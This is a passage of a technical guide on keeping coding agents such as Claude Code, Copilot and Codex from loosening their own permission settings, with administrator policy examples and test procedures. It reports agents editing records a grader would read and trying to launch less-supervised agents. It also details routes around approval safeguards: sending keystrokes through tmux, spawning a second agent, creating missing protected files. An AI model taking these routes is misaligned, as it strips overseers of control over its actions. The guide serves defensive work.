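These agents aimed to change the record they expected a grader to read, which goes well beyond working around a blocked command. But the 7 percent figure doesn't apply to agents in general, because METR analyzed only agents that had joined the unauthorized communication. METR also relied heavily on AI to read the transcripts and warns that this AI was often unreliable. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* adds that the evaluation settings did not reflect the company's production environment.

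None of these sources reports how often agents edit their own approval settings unprompted. The closest evidence is the attempts to launch a second agent with fewer checks, which fit Kaplan's finding that coding agents generally refused to weaken their own settings but would weaken another agent's. The behavior appears rare, but coding agents take so many actions that designers can't ignore it.

### A lock at launch

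Claude Code has a launch-time lock on `bypassPermissions`, its loosest mode. A session can enter that mode only if the user made it available at the start, with a command-line flag or through a settings file outside the project. The lock works because the user decides before the agent has read anything, so a hostile web page can't influence the choice.

Anthropic also states that asking Claude in chat to change the mode doesn't work. The harness stores the mode and changes it through its own controls, not in response to what the model writes. But a chat request can still lead the agent to edit a settings file, which can affect a later session. In *Claude Code's Helpful Escalation of Privileges*, lpci describes telling Claude Code to block pushes and web access and letting it modify its own configuration to do so. Those edits made the agent stricter, but they also made editing its own settings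 a normal part of its work. Settings files therefore still need guards even with the launch lock in place.

The lock protects only people who leave it on. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 25 percent of interactive sessions start in bypass mode. Another flag makes bypass mode available without turning it on, which leaves the lock off for the whole session.

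In a session with bypass mode enabled, one of the options for approving a plan also switches the session to that mode, which removes further prompts. A prompt for a single shell command may also offer to approve the command and switch the session to auto mode. A person makes both changes, but asking about the mode separately would be safer, so that a user who only means to accept a plan can't also remove the prompts.

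The lock also applies to only one session, so it doesn't stop an agent from starting another session with looser flags, as Claude Fable 5.1 tried to do. A harness should therefore treat launching another agent as a change of mode. Claude Code's auto mode does this for its own subagents, the helper agents that the main agent starts. According to Anthropic, the classifier reviews a subagent's task before the subagent starts, then checks each of its actions. Claude Code ignores any permission mode set in the subagent's definition.

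### Warning dialogs

VS Code has no comparable launch lock for its Copilot sessions, where users can change the permission level at any time. Instead, it shows a warning dialog the first time a user selects one of its looser options. Microsoft lists four of these:

- Assisted permissions, in which a model judges each tool call and the user sees only the calls it doesn't approve
- Allow all, which runs every tool call without confirmation
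- Autopilot, which also answers the agent's questions automatically and continues until it considers the task complete
- the global auto-approval setting, which applies in every workspace

Claude Code shows a similar warning the first time someone starts an interactive session with bypass mode enabled, and exits if the user declines.

These dialogs offer little protection against an agent once the user has accepted them. Anthropic explains that Claude Code saves the acceptance in the user settings, so it is also an approval value that the agent must not be able to write.

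A dialog also works only if someone is there to answer it, and Claude Code doesn't show the warning in non-interactive sessions, which scripts use. But it won't start a background session in bypass mode until the user has accepted the warning in an interactive session. Non-interactive sessions would be safer under the same rule, although automated build machines would then need another way to record a person's consent.

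Some choices loosen approvals without looking like a change of mode. In VS Code's Agents window, users can run a session in a worktree, a separate working copy of the project. Worktree sessions always use Allow all, so choosing where the agent's edits go can also remove the approval prompts.

Showing the warning every time would probably make people stop reading it. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97 percent of its permission prompts but reject 39 percent of its plans, and takes this as a sign that users examine other dialogs more carefully. But a user may reject a plan simply to improve it, so the comparison is weak evidence that people would read a rare warning about the mode.

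Always displaying the current mode would help users notice a change they hadn't intended. Claude Code shows the mode in its status bar. But if a local session enters bypass mode while someone is following it from Anthropic's website or phone app, the display there doesn't change. A person supervising from a phone could therefore believe that approval prompts are still on.

### When the agent can press the keys

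In a terminal, Claude Code users switch modes by pressing Shift+Tab. A control like this depends on only a person being able to press the keys. But a terminal program receives keystrokes as a stream of characters, which is the same whether a person or other software sent it. Tools such as tmux, which manages several terminals at once, can send keystrokes to a program. If the agent can use such a tool on its own terminal, it can operate the menus and answer the approval prompts meant for its user. An agent that controls the mouse and keyboard of a desktop could also answer a warning dialog.

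Since version 2.1.198, Claude Code's classifier has by default blocked the agent from sending keystrokes to its own interface through tmux. According to Anthropic, the classifier treats this as Claude changing its own permissions or oversight. That is the right category, because the danger comes from what the keystrokes control.

The classifier works only in auto mode and, by default, in plan mode when auto mode is available. In Manual mode, a command that sends keystrokes would normally need the user's approval, but a broad allow rule could let it run without a prompt. The launch lock then limits the damage, since no key press can switch a session to bypass mode if the user started it without that mode. The lock doesn't stop keystrokes from selecting `acceptEdits` or auto mode, or from answering a prompt.

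A more reliable solution is to run the agent's commands where they can't reach the terminal or desktop that controls the harness, for example in a container or under a separate account. Before switching to a looser mode, a harness could also require the user to confirm the change on another device the agent can't operate, such as the user's phone.

### The auto mode classifier as a guard

In auto mode, the classifier takes over most of the user's approval decisions, including those about the agent's own settings. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists modifying the agent's own permission configuration among the actions the classifier blocks by default. Since version 2.1.205, the classifier has also blocked writes to session transcripts, which protects the record a person would use to review the agent's work.

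The classifier reviews an action in two stages. A fast first stage gives only a yes or no and errs toward blocking. If it flags the action, a second stage reasons about the same material before deciding. Anthropic chose that material to keep the agent, and anyone who has misled the agent, from arguing for approval.

| Material | Does the classifier read it? | Reason or consequence |
|---|---|---|
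| The user's messages | Yes | They establish what the user authorized |
| The agent's tool calls | Yes, except read-only lookups | The classifier judges what the agent does |
| `CLAUDE.md` | Yes | The project's instructions apply to the classifier too, though the agent may be able to edit this file |
| The agent's explanations | No | The agent could use them to justify a bad action |
| Tool results, such as web pages and command output | No | They may contain injected instructions |

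Suppose a web page misleads the agent into trying to add an allow rule. The classifier never reads the page, so the injected text can't mislead it directly. It sees only that the agent is trying to edit the settings without a request from the user. A separate check scans tool results and warns the agent about suspicious text, but the classifier doesn't depend on that check.

Withholding tool results also has a drawback. If a user asks the agent to apply the settings in a project's setup guide, the classifier can't read the guide to confirm that a rule came from it. Anthropic tested a version that read the agent's explanations and tool results, and it performed worse on actions that went beyond the user's request. A version that read only tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked some actions that the user had plainly asked for.

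In auto mode, the classifier also decides on writes to protected paths, so no person has to see them. Users can add an ask rule for the settings files to decide on these edits themselves, or a deny rule to block them. Claude Code applies both kinds of rule before it runs the classifier, so an ask rule appears to replace the classifier's check with a person's. Requiring both checks would be safer for changes to approval settings.

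Most of the classifier's default blocks, including the one on bypassing auto mode, are what Anthropic calls soft blocks, which the user can override with a message that directly and specifically describes the action. For example, "force-push this branch" authorizes a force push, but "clean up the repo" doesn't. Users can also add hard blocks, which the classifier should enforce even if the user asks for the blocked action. Telling the agent in chat not to change something works only while that message remains in the conversation, and Claude Code may remove the message when condensing a long session.

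A model still makes these decisions, and it makes mistakes. In Anthropic's early tests, the classifier blocked only 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions but missed 17 percent of 52 real actions where an agent had gone too far. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be about 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. Settings are vulnerable to this error because the classifier may mistake a user's complaint about too many prompts for a request for a new allow rule.

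Later results are better, but they come from different tests. The classifier's miss rate on synthetic attacks fell from 12 to 7 percent after the safety company Apollo Research found successful attacks and Anthropic strengthened the classifier. Neither of Anthropic's two articles on auto mode gives a separate miss rate for changes to the agent's own settings. Anthropic's documentation warns that auto mode "does not guarantee safety".

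People may do much worse than the classifier on routine prompts. In a study that Anthropic published when it made auto mode the default, 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary requests. Of these commands, the testers stopped 143 (13.6 percent) and auto mode blocked 937 (89 percent). The testers and auto mode together would have stopped 943, six more than auto mode alone. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. But the share they stopped also fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

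The study is a strong argument against relying on another routine prompt to protect the settings. But it doesn't justify letting the classifier approve changes to them, because the classifier can only estimate whether the user consented. The classifier is more useful as a filter that blocks bad changes before a person deliberately decides on the rest.

### Allow rules that the agent proposes

A person can control every change of mode and still give the agent too much freedom by accepting a broad allow rule. When a prompt offers to save a rule, that rule is based on a command the agent chose, so text that influenced the agent can also influence the rule.

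Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Code and Codex in *From Approval to Abuse*. They found that after the user approved a rule the agent had proposed, the agent completed a harmful task without another prompt in 47 of 58 eligible cases.

Many users already accept broad permissions. Anthropic reports that in June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had manually created an allow rule for shell commands. About 5 percent of users allowed every shell command, and another 43 percent allowed an interpreter such as Python or Node. An interpreter runs whatever code it receives, so allowing Python without restriction is almost the same as allowing everything. These users wrote the rules themselves, so the figures don't measure how often people accept an agent's proposal, but they suggest that many users wouldn't find a broad rule unusual.

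Claude Code suspends broad rules of this kind while auto mode is on, because they would let commands skip the classifier, and restores them when the user leaves auto mode. Some commands may therefore run with no review after a user switches to Manual mode for closer control. Deleting the broad rules prevents this.

Claude Code can also propose rules for the classifier. Its `/auto-mode-setup` command drafts a description of the repositories and services that the classifier should trust, and sometimes adds rules about what to allow or block. Anthropic says the draft draws on sources that include the project's README, its configuration files, and commands the agent ran in recent sessions. Other people may have written some of those files, and the agent chose the commands.

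The user must accept or reject the whole draft. Claude Code saves an accepted draft in the user settings, where it affects later sessions in every project. Claude Code may offer to run this command after the classifier has blocked several actions, when an interrupted user is most likely to want fewer blocks. It would be safer to let users accept entries one at a time and see where each came from. For now, users should read every entry before accepting the draft, then open the settings file and delete any entry they can't explain.

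### One-time, session and permanent grants

The risk of an allow rule depends on how many actions it covers and how long it lasts. In VS Code's Copilot sessions, Microsoft lets users allow commands, websites and files once, for the session or permanently. The first column of the table uses these three durations. F(*c*) is again the set of actions that run without anyone's consent.

| Grant | What it adds to F(*c*) | When it ends | Main weakness |
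|---|---|---|---|
| One-time | Nothing after the approved action | When the action is complete | Many prompts, which people may stop reading |
| Session | Every matching action | When the session ends | Hostile text that the agent reads later in the session can exploit it |
| Permanent | Every matching action, in later sessions too | When someone removes it | Users forget about it |

Suppose a developer's agent runs the same build command 20 times in each of 200 sessions a year. One-time grants would require 4,000 approvals, session grants 200, and a permanent grant one. Session grants remove 95 percent of the prompts, and each grant expires when its session ends. A permanent grant avoids the other 199 prompts but stays in place all year, while the build script and the material the agent reads keep changing.

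Session grants are a good default for commands that the agent repeats often. A broad session grant is still unsafe, because an agent with unrestricted use of Python can do serious damage in one session. A permanent rule for one exact command that only reads information may be less dangerous than a broad session grant. `npm test` runs code that the agent may have edited, so a permanent grant for it is suitable only inside a sandbox.

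VS Code makes "Allow Once" the default for terminal commands, web fetches and file access. For a command, the user can save an approval for either the exact text or a suggested prefix, which also allows other arguments. For a file, the prompt may also offer to approve a folder, but if the file is in a Git repository, the approval covers the whole repository. Someone who means to allow edits in one subfolder could therefore allow them across the project.

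Users can also remove the option of lasting approval from a particular tool's prompts in VS Code by setting the tool to `false` in `chat.tools.eligibleForAutoApproval`. This makes sense for any tool that can change approvals or start another agent. The command "Chat: Reset Tool Confirmations" clears all saved approvals, which helps users who no longer remember what they allowed.

Modes, like allow rules, can last too long. Microsoft recommends turning on Allow all for a single session, rather than using the global setting, when users don't need auto-approval in every workspace. Claude Code's VS Code extension remembers a user's last choice of Manual, Edit automatically or Auto, but applies bypass mode only to the current conversation. Anthropic says its desktop app remembers the selected mode for each folder and names only Plan as an exception, so the app appears to remember bypass mode too.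 Ending bypass mode with each conversation is safer because the user has to choose it again for the next one.

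## Put the limits under an administrator's control

Managed settings prevent the user from changing a limit. An agent normally runs with its user's rights, so it can't change the limit either unless it gains higher rights.

A limit set by an administrator also protects against a user's carelessness, because someone who clicks through a warning without reading it can't turn on a mode that the administrator has removed.

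### When an administrator's limit holds

An administrator's account must own both the file that stores the limit and the folders above it. Copilot's clients check part of this. According to GitHub (2026), root (the administrator account on macOS and Linux) must own a managed settings file, which can't be a symbolic link or writable by everyone. An agent without administrator rights therefore can't supply a policy by creating a missing file.

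Settings called "managed" aren't necessarily under an administrator's control, especially on Windows. Anthropic's *Deploy managed settings* lists HKCU, a part of the Windows registry, as a source and describes it as user-writable. Claude Code uses it only when no administrator's source supplies a policy. On Windows, Codex reads its managed defaults from the user's home folder. Its stricter requirements file is under `%ProgramData%`, where Windows normally lets ordinary users create folders, so an administrator should create Codex's folder there first and restrict it.

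The administrator also has to own whatever the policy refers to. Microsoft's *Manage AI settings in enterprise environments* warns administrators against making a repository's hook a managed hook while its script stays in the workspace. The agent could then edit the script, and the harness would run it outside the sandbox on the administrator's authority.

The agent must also lack administrator rights and any way to gain them without a password. On Linux and macOS, Claude Code won't start in bypass mode as root unless it is in a recognized sandbox. This prevents a session that has almost no prompts and can also rewrite the policy, but it doesn't block bypass mode on an ordinary account that can become root without a password.

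Even a well-protected setting achieves little if the harness treats it only as a default. OpenAI's *Managed configuration* separates requirements, which users can't override, from managed defaults, which they can change during a session. In Claude Code and Copilot, `permissions.defaultMode` only sets the starting mode, so an administrator who sets it to manual approval hasn't forbidden the other modes.

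### The keys in three products

Administrators can control VS Code through two overlapping systems. Device policies control the editor on a managed machine, while Copilot's managed settings apply to several Copilot programs, including its command-line version, Copilot CLI. The table gives the main keys for each product.

| Where the administrator sets it | Key and value | Effect | What it leaves open |
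|---|---|---|---|
| VS Code device policy | `ChatToolsAutoApprove`: `false` | Blocks global auto-approval; prompts offer only one-time approval, and VS Code ignores saved tool approvals | Permission levels chosen for one session |
| VS Code device policy | `ChatToolsEligibleForAutoApproval`: `false` for a named tool | In the older Local harness, the tool always needs approval; in Copilot sessions, Allow all disappears for the whole session | In Copilot sessions, a reviewing model or a saved session approval can still approve the tool |
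| Copilot managed settings | `permissions.disableBypassPermissionsMode`: `"disable"` | Blocks Allow all and global auto-approval in VS Code, and the equivalent options in Copilot CLI | Assisted permissions |
| Copilot managed settings | `permissions.disableAssistedPermissionsMode`: `true` | Blocks Assisted permissions | Bypass mode, which has its own key |
| Claude Code managed settings | `permissions.disableBypassPermissionsMode`: `"disable"` | Blocks `bypassPermissions` | Auto mode and allow rules |
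| Claude Code managed settings | `permissions.disableAutoMode`: `"disable"` | Removes auto mode, including from running sessions | `acceptEdits` and allow rules |
| Codex `requirements.toml` | `allowed_approval_policies`: `["untrusted", "on-request"]` | Blocks the policy `never` | Full access without a sandbox, if the next key is missing |
| Codex `requirements.toml` | `allowed_sandbox_modes`: `["read-only", "workspace-write"]` | Blocks `danger-full-access` | Commands that someone approves to run outside the sandbox |

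The policy on individual tools is the easiest to misread. According to the reference table in Microsoft's *Centrally manage VS Code settings with policies*, a tool barred from automatic approval always requires confirmation, but Microsoft's newer guidance limits that to the Local harness. To require a person's approval for a particular action in Copilot sessions, an administrator should use a managed `permissions.ask` rule. According to GitHub's *Enterprise managed settings*, bypass mode, hooks and earlier approvals can't satisfy such a rule, so the prompt appears every time. These rules can cover shell commands, file reads, file edits and web addresses.

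On June 17, GitHub's *Enterprise-managed settings now support bypass permission controls* (2026) introduced the Copilot key that blocks bypass mode, ten months after Microsoft published the Copilot flaw. In July, GitHub added support for delivering the key through a `managed-settings.json` file on the machine, in `/etc/github-copilot/` on Linux and in equivalent system folders on macOS and Windows.

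When an administrator bans auto mode in Claude Code, running sessions leave auto mode once they receive the change, and they show the user the reason. Claude Code reloads a managed settings file when the file changes, checks device management policies every 30 minutes, and checks Anthropic's server for changes every hour. Before version 2.1.251, a running session kept auto mode until it ended. Requiring a minimum version doesn't solve this, because the requirement stops an outdated copy from starting but doesn't end an open session. The safest course after any new ban is to have developers update and restart Claude Code.

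If a value is forbidden, Codex switches to a permitted one and notifies the user. The requirements apply whichever file or command-line option supplied the value, so a trusted project can't get around them by setting the approval policy to `never`. Managed command rules can also only tighten the limits. They can require a prompt or forbid a command but can't allow one, and the strictest matching rule applies.

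### When the policy fails to arrive

Administrators can place a policy on each machine, as a file or through device management software, or have the harness fetch it from the vendor's server. A policy on the server is easier to update, but it may be missing when a session starts. Anthropic says that on a machine with no saved copy, Claude Code may open a session before the policy arrives, and continues without it if the download fails. Codex also continues without its cloud requirements if it has no valid saved copy and can't fetch them.

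The `forceRemoteSettingsRefresh` key changes this in Claude Code and Copilot. When the key is on, Claude Code exits if it can't download the policy, and VS Code blocks Copilot's features until it can. A network failure then stops developers from using the agent. The key protects the first session only if it is already on the machine.

The saved copy also needs protection. Claude Code keeps its copy in `~/.claude`, which the user's account can normally write to, while Codex signs its copy. Anthropic considers settings on the device stronger because the operating system can stop users from changing them.

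Using both methods in Claude Code can accidentally remove a limit. By default, Claude Code uses the highest-ranked source that contains any policy and ignores most of what the others contain. If an administrator bans bypass mode in a file on every machine, and a colleague later uses the central console to choose a default model, the ban stops applying without warning because the console ranks higher. To prevent this, administrators can repeat the ban in the console or, since version 2.1.242, set `managedSourcesBehavior` to `"merge"` to combine the sources.

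The other two products avoid this problem. Codex fills in missing fields from lower-ranked sources, and Copilot enforces a ban on bypass mode no matter which source sets it.

Copilot CLI and VS Code also handle policy mistakes differently. Copilot CLI blocks bypass mode even when it doesn't recognize the bypass key's value, whereas a syntax error in a VS Code device policy leaves the affected setting unenforced.

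### A configuration for 20 developers

Suppose 20 developers have company laptops without administrator rights. They all use Copilot in VS Code, and some also run Claude Code or Codex in a terminal. The company wants to stop agents from approving their own actions, but it doesn't want to dictate how each developer works.

| Matter | Fixed for everyone | Each developer may choose | A project may tighten |
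|---|---|---|---|
| Modes | No bypass mode, Allow all or `never` | Manual approval, or auto mode or Assisted permissions where available | Turn off auto mode in Claude Code |
| Pushing code | A person approves each push | Whether to approve it | Forbid pushes in Claude Code |
| Agents' settings files | Claude Code and Copilot may not edit them | Edit them by hand or apply a patch | Protect more files in Claude Code |
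| Sandbox | On | Stricter limits | Choose `read-only` in Codex |

The Claude Code file starts sessions in Manual mode and blocks edits to the settings of all three products:

```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "defaultMode": "default",
    "disableBypassPermissionsMode": "disable",
    "ask": ["Bash(git push *)"],
    "deny": [
      "Edit(//**/.claude/settings*.json)",
      "Edit(//**/.codex/**)",
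      "Edit(//**/.vscode/**)"
    ]
  },
  "sandbox": { "enabled": true }
}
```

Claude Code applies the `ask` rule even in auto mode. According to Anthropic, it also adds `Edit` deny rules to the sandbox's limits, so these rules should block edits by scripts as well as by the edit tool. The team should still test the wildcards on each operating system.

The Copilot file also needs a list of permitted actions:

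```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "defaultMode": "manual",
    "disableBypassPermissionsMode": "disable",
    "ask": ["Shell(git push *)"],
    "deny": ["Edit(/.vscode/**)", "Edit(/.claude/**)", "Edit(/.codex/**)"],
    "allow": ["Read(/**)", "Edit(/src/**)", "Shell(npm test)"]
  },
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "allowBypass": false,
    "failIfUnavailable": true
  }
}
```

Once an administrator writes even one managed rule, Copilot requires approval for every supported action that matches no rule. Without the `allow` line, the rule about pushes would also cause prompts for ordinary edits. The last sandbox key makes Copilot stop working if it can't enforce the sandbox.

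The Codex file is shorter:

```toml
allowed_sandbox_modes = ["read-only", "workspace-write"]
allowed_approval_policies = ["on-request", "untrusted"]
allowed_approvals_reviewers = ["user"]

[rules]
prefix_rules = [
  { pattern = [{ token = "git" }, { token = "push" }], decision = "prompt" },
]
```

The third line prevents developers from letting Codex send approval requests to a reviewing model, which could then approve the pushes. The file doesn't stop Codex from editing `.claude` or `.vscode`, so the protection across the three products is incomplete. The company could add a permission profile to its managed defaults that makes those folders read-only, but users can change defaults.

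All three push rules depend on recognizing the command, so a script that pushes may not trigger them. The company should also protect important branches on the server that hosts the code.

These files limit the agent's autonomy, but a project can still loosen approvals within those limits. A trusted repository can add an allow rule in Claude Code, or change a developer's Codex policy from `untrusted` to `on-request`. Claude Code's `allowManagedPermissionRulesOnly` setting would block the allow rule, but it would also block all other permission rules from users and projects, including those that forbid commands. This team is better off without the setting because the managed `ask` and `deny` rules already cover its most serious risks. A company that works with many outside repositories might choose to use it.

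Exceptions are harder to arrange. Suppose three of the developers run unattended jobs and want bypass mode for them. In August 2026, GitHub (2026) announced that a team's file could lift the ban on bypass mode, but according to the current reference, it can't do so once any source has imposed the ban. Claude Code's central console can't apply separate settings to a group, although administrators can install a different file on the three developers' machines. Codex accepts policies for groups but applies only the first that matches a user, so a short policy for the three could leave them without limits that everyone else has. It would be simpler to run the jobs in containers with their own policy files and few credentials.

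### A policy binds only its own harness

The company needed three files because none of these products enforces another's policy. GitHub (2026) calls any client outside the policy a gap, so in July it extended Copilot's managed settings to the desktop app and cloud agent. Coverage can differ even among one vendor's products. Cowork, a feature of Anthropic's desktop app, runs on Claude Code but never fetches the policy from the central console, so it needs a policy on the device.

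VS Code can run Claude and Codex as alternative harnesses, but neither can enforce Copilot's managed settings, so Microsoft disables both whenever such settings apply. Any managed setting can trigger this, even one that only configures usage reporting, so a company could lose both harnesses without restricting approvals at all. The policy is crude but sensible, because an administrator who had banned bypass mode might otherwise assume the ban covered every agent in the editor.

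Since version 1.147, administrators can restore either harness by naming it in `vscode.allowedHarnesses`. Microsoft warns that a restored harness will run without Copilot's managed controls. Anyone who restores the Claude harness should also install Claude Code's managed settings file. VS Code builds that harness on Anthropic's Agent SDK, whose sessions read the file, so the file's limits should apply to it.

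The Local harness has a similar gap, because it doesn't enforce Copilot's managed sandbox or some of Copilot's permission rules. Setting `vscode.temporaryAllowLocalHarness` to `false` blocks the Local, Claude and Codex harnesses together. That suits the 20 developers, who run Claude and Codex in a terminal.

The ban on the Claude and Codex harnesses applies only inside VS Code, so the terminal versions still need their own policies. An agent the company doesn't know about has no policy. Developers, and agents that are free to install packages, can often install one in a home folder without administrator rights. A policy file also restricts only the machines that receive it, according to GitHub's *Configuring enterprise-managed settings*.

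### A developer with no administrator

People who work alone can be their own administrator by creating a second account with administrator rights, using it to install the managed settings, and doing their daily work in an ordinary account. Claude Code and Codex both read a policy file from a system folder, and VS Code on Linux reads device policies from `/etc/vscode/policy.json`. The developer can still change a limit, but only by signing in to the administrator account.

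This arrangement protects only the limits. The agent can still read and change everything in the developer's ordinary account that its sandbox and approvals allow, including private documents and saved logins. Running the agent under a third account, with access to little besides the project, reduces that exposure. The network and any login the developer gives the agent remain exposed, as does the project, including settings files that the developer's own editor may later load.

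A container is another way to keep the limits out of the agent's reach. The developer decides from outside which folders and networks the container can use, and the agent can't change those choices unless the container gives it control of the host. Settings inside the container are less trustworthy, since the agent may have administrator rights there.

OpenAI warns that if Codex runs with full access in the container, a malicious project can steal anything inside, including Codex's credentials. Microsoft makes a similar point about the user's keys, which development containers often receive from the host. OpenAI's example container also stores Codex's configuration on a persistent mount, so a loosened approval setting could survive a rebuild of the container. Mounting the configuration read-only would prevent that. The shared project folder also needs protection, because an editor task that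 the agent adds inside the container could later run on the host.

In a cloud session, the vendor runs the agent on its own machines and sets the outer limits. The agent can't reach the developer's computer or change its settings. Claude Code's cloud sessions don't offer bypass mode, but they approve file edits automatically in every mode. Codex's cloud containers install a project's dependencies before the agent starts. They then remove any secrets configured for that step and, unless the user has enabled internet access, disconnect the network before starting the agent.

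The code is still exposed, along with any service the session can reach. The developer also has to rely on the vendor to maintain the isolation. The changes a session sends back to the repository can include a new hook or allow rule that takes effect when someone opens the project locally, so developers should check for these before merging.

For a solo developer, the second account is the easiest of these measures to set up and suits supervised work on trusted code. A container or cloud session is better for unfamiliar repositories and unattended jobs, because it also limits the damage the agent can do without changing its approval settings.

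## Test the protection and watch for changes

Whether a settings file is out of an agent's reach depends on the product's version, the operating system, the mode and which files already exist. Documentation can lag behind the code, as OpenAI's did on missing folders, so it isn't enough to confirm that a particular machine is protected. A team can check by openly asking the agent to change each setting and seeing whether the harness blocks the change, asks a person to approve it or lets it through.

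### The acceptance test

The test needs a disposable machine that has the same operating system, product versions and managed settings as the real machines, but no credentials or real code. A virtual machine is better than a container because OpenAI warns that Codex's Linux sandbox may not work inside Docker.

In the worked example from the inventory, eight items were within the agent's write scope. Three routes lead to each one: the agent's edit tool, a shell command and a second agent. The file may also be present or absent at the start, which makes

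8 × 3 × 2 = 48 checks.

Confirming that the agent can't reach the other three items brings the total to 66. If a file has its own configuration folder, such as `.codex`, the tester should run the absent check twice, once with the folder empty and once without it.

Each check has four steps:

1. Start a session in the loosest mode that people on the team use.
2. Ask for one harmless change, naming the file and the change.
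3. If a prompt appears, check before answering that it shows the file's real path and that the file on disk is still the same. Then refuse, and look at the file again.
4. Write down the outcome and restore the machine from a snapshot.

A harmless change can be a comment in a launch script, or a hook that only writes the time to a log file. An allow rule for a command that doesn't exist is especially useful because it permits nothing but still counts as loosening, so a harness that inspects the content of edits should stop it. To test the shell route, the agent should run a small script that makes the change, so that the file's path doesn't appear in the command.

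If the model itself declines, the check doesn't count as a pass because it hasn't tested the harness. Codex's `codex sandbox` command runs a program under the sandbox with no model involved, and on macOS it can log what the sandbox denied.

A refusal is also weak evidence of protection unless the same route works on an ordinary file. When retesting a Claude Code flaw, paddo included such a control, using a script that only added a time stamp to a marker file. The file stayed empty under Claude Code, but running Git directly added a time stamp, so the test could have detected the flaw.

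One test run is enough for a fixed rule but not for a reviewing model. If a classifier blocks a change in all 20 runs, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14 percent, at 95 percent confidence. If the tester openly asks for the change, Claude Code's auto mode may treat the request as authorization. The test then shows whether a person sees the change before it is made, but not how well the classifier stops changes that nobody requested.

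### How to read a failure

Here are 18 of the 48 results from an imaginary test.

| Item | File at the start | Edit tool | Shell command | Second agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-of-session hook | Present | Asked | Refused | Refused |
| Start-of-session hook | Absent | Asked | **Changed** | Refused |
| MCP server entry | Present | Asked | Refused | **Changed** |
| MCP server entry | Absent | Asked | Refused | **Changed** |
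| Launch script | Present | **Changed** | **Changed** | **Changed** |
| Launch script | Absent | **Changed** | **Changed** | **Changed** |

The hook fails only when the file is missing, so the sandbox protects the existing file but not its path. This flaw caused CVE-2026-25725. The MCP server entry fails only through the second agent, which doesn't have that file on its protected list. The launch script fails everywhere because neither product treats it as a setting. The team could add the script to both protected lists or move it out of the project.

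Whenever a test write succeeds, the tester should restart the harness and see whether the new value takes effect, since a later check, such as Codex's review of changed hooks, may stop it. If a check does stop it, the write is still worth blocking, but less urgent than one that takes effect at the next start.

### When to repeat the tests

A team should repeat the tests after any update to the harness or editor, and after adding an extension, an MCP server or another agent. It should also retest when the default mode changes, even if nobody has edited a file. When Anthropic made auto mode the default, for example, decisions on protected paths went to the classifier instead of the user. Claude Code can update itself, so a script should record its version at each start and report any change.

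Repaired flaws can come back. According to paddo, Anthropic first fixed a Claude Code flaw involving a repository's Git settings in version 2.0.71. On June 26, 2026, Manifold Security reported the same problem, and Anthropic patched it in version 2.1.196. A cloud review command, added after the first fix, lacked the protection and left a second route open. Manifold confirmed that this route still worked on September 1, in version 2.1.252. Expert Insights' *Hackers can get Claude Code, Cursor and other AI agents to hack* also reports that a second method remained after the main repair.

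It isn't clear whether an update broke the original fix or the fix had missed a case. Either way, a team that tested once after version 2.0.71 would have had false confidence. Release notes wouldn't have helped, because paddo found no mention of the two repairs in the changelog for the versions that contained them or for later ones.

The same protection can also fail again for a new reason. Claude Code 2.1.53 fixed CVE-2026-33068, which let a project's settings suppress the trust dialog. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-40068* describes another way to skip that dialog. Versions 2.1.63 to 2.1.83 relied on an unchecked file in the repository to decide whether the user had already trusted the folder. A test that repeated only the old case would have passed. A better test checks that the dialog appears in every kind of folder the team opens, such as a fresh clone, a second working copy and an unpacked archive.

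An update can also weaken a dialog without removing it. Utevsky reports in *TrustFall* that Claude Code's trust dialog once warned that a project's MCP configuration could run code, and let the user continue with MCP disabled. Version 2.1 replaced this warning and option with a general question about trusting the project. Testers should therefore keep screenshots of the dialogs and compare them across versions. They should also test unattended runs separately, since Utevsky found that the trust dialog doesn't appear in them.

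### Detect changes between tests

A file-integrity check computes a hash of every file in the inventory and compares each hash with a saved list. The list should also record which of these files don't exist, so that the check detects any that are created later. Both the list and the program that reads it should belong to an account that the agent can't use. VentureBeat reports that endpoint detection tools treat writes to JSON files as normal developer behavior, so general security software may not catch these changes.

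Some changes will be legitimate, since clicking "don't ask again" also edits a settings file. The check should therefore show the developer the changed lines and ask whether they recognize them. For shared repositories, Utevsky recommends an automatic check that fails when a pull request adds or changes `.mcp.json`, so that a person has to review the change.

Claude Code can also log or block settings changes during a session, using a `ConfigChange` hook. Anthropic says the hook runs when an outside process or an editor modifies a settings file, but doesn't say whether it runs when the agent's own edit tool makes the change, so a tester should confirm that it does. Anthropic's example puts the hook in the user settings file, but an agent that can write to that file could delete the hook, so managed settings are a safer place for it.

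Logs can record changes that leave no trace in a file, such as a key press that switches modes. According to documentation from the software company Elastic, Claude Code can export an event called `permission_mode_changed`, with the old mode, the new mode and what triggered the switch. Niemi, also writing for Elastic, notes that another event shows whether the user approved a call or Claude Code approved it automatically. Codex has a similar event for each decision, but OpenAI leaves this export off by default.

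The logs must go where the agent can't alter them. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI OpenTelemetry Observability*, recommends write-once storage, which protects only the events that reach it. An agent that could turn off the export in Codex's user settings would leave no later record, so this storage doesn't guarantee a tamper-proof record of every autonomous action attempted, as Vaughan claims. Vaughan also suggests keeping a 10 percent sample for routine monitoring in large teams. If the sampling applied to mode changes, the team would lose nine out of ten of them, so it should keep every mode change.

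Missing events should therefore raise an alarm too. Anthropic says Claude Code emits a session count at the start of each session if the team exports metrics. If a developer has clearly used the agent but no count arrives, somebody should find out why.

Finally, a team can compare the setting in force with the one it intended. This catches a start-up flag or environment variable that loosens approvals without changing any watched file. The event Codex logs when a conversation starts includes the approval policy and sandbox, so the log server can compare both with the intended values. For other products, a script can regularly ask the agent to run a harmless command that no rule pre-approves. If the command runs without a prompt, approvals are looser than the team believes.

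### When an unexplained change appears

The order of the response matters, because a changed setting may start a program the next time someone opens the project.

1. **Stop every agent on the machine and disconnect it from the network.** Don't restart the harness or reopen the folder in an editor.
2. **Copy the evidence.** Save the changed file, its timestamps, the session transcripts and the logs to another machine.
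3. **Look for an innocent cause.** Ask the developer, and check the version history and the log of approvals. If a person made the change knowingly, the response can end here.
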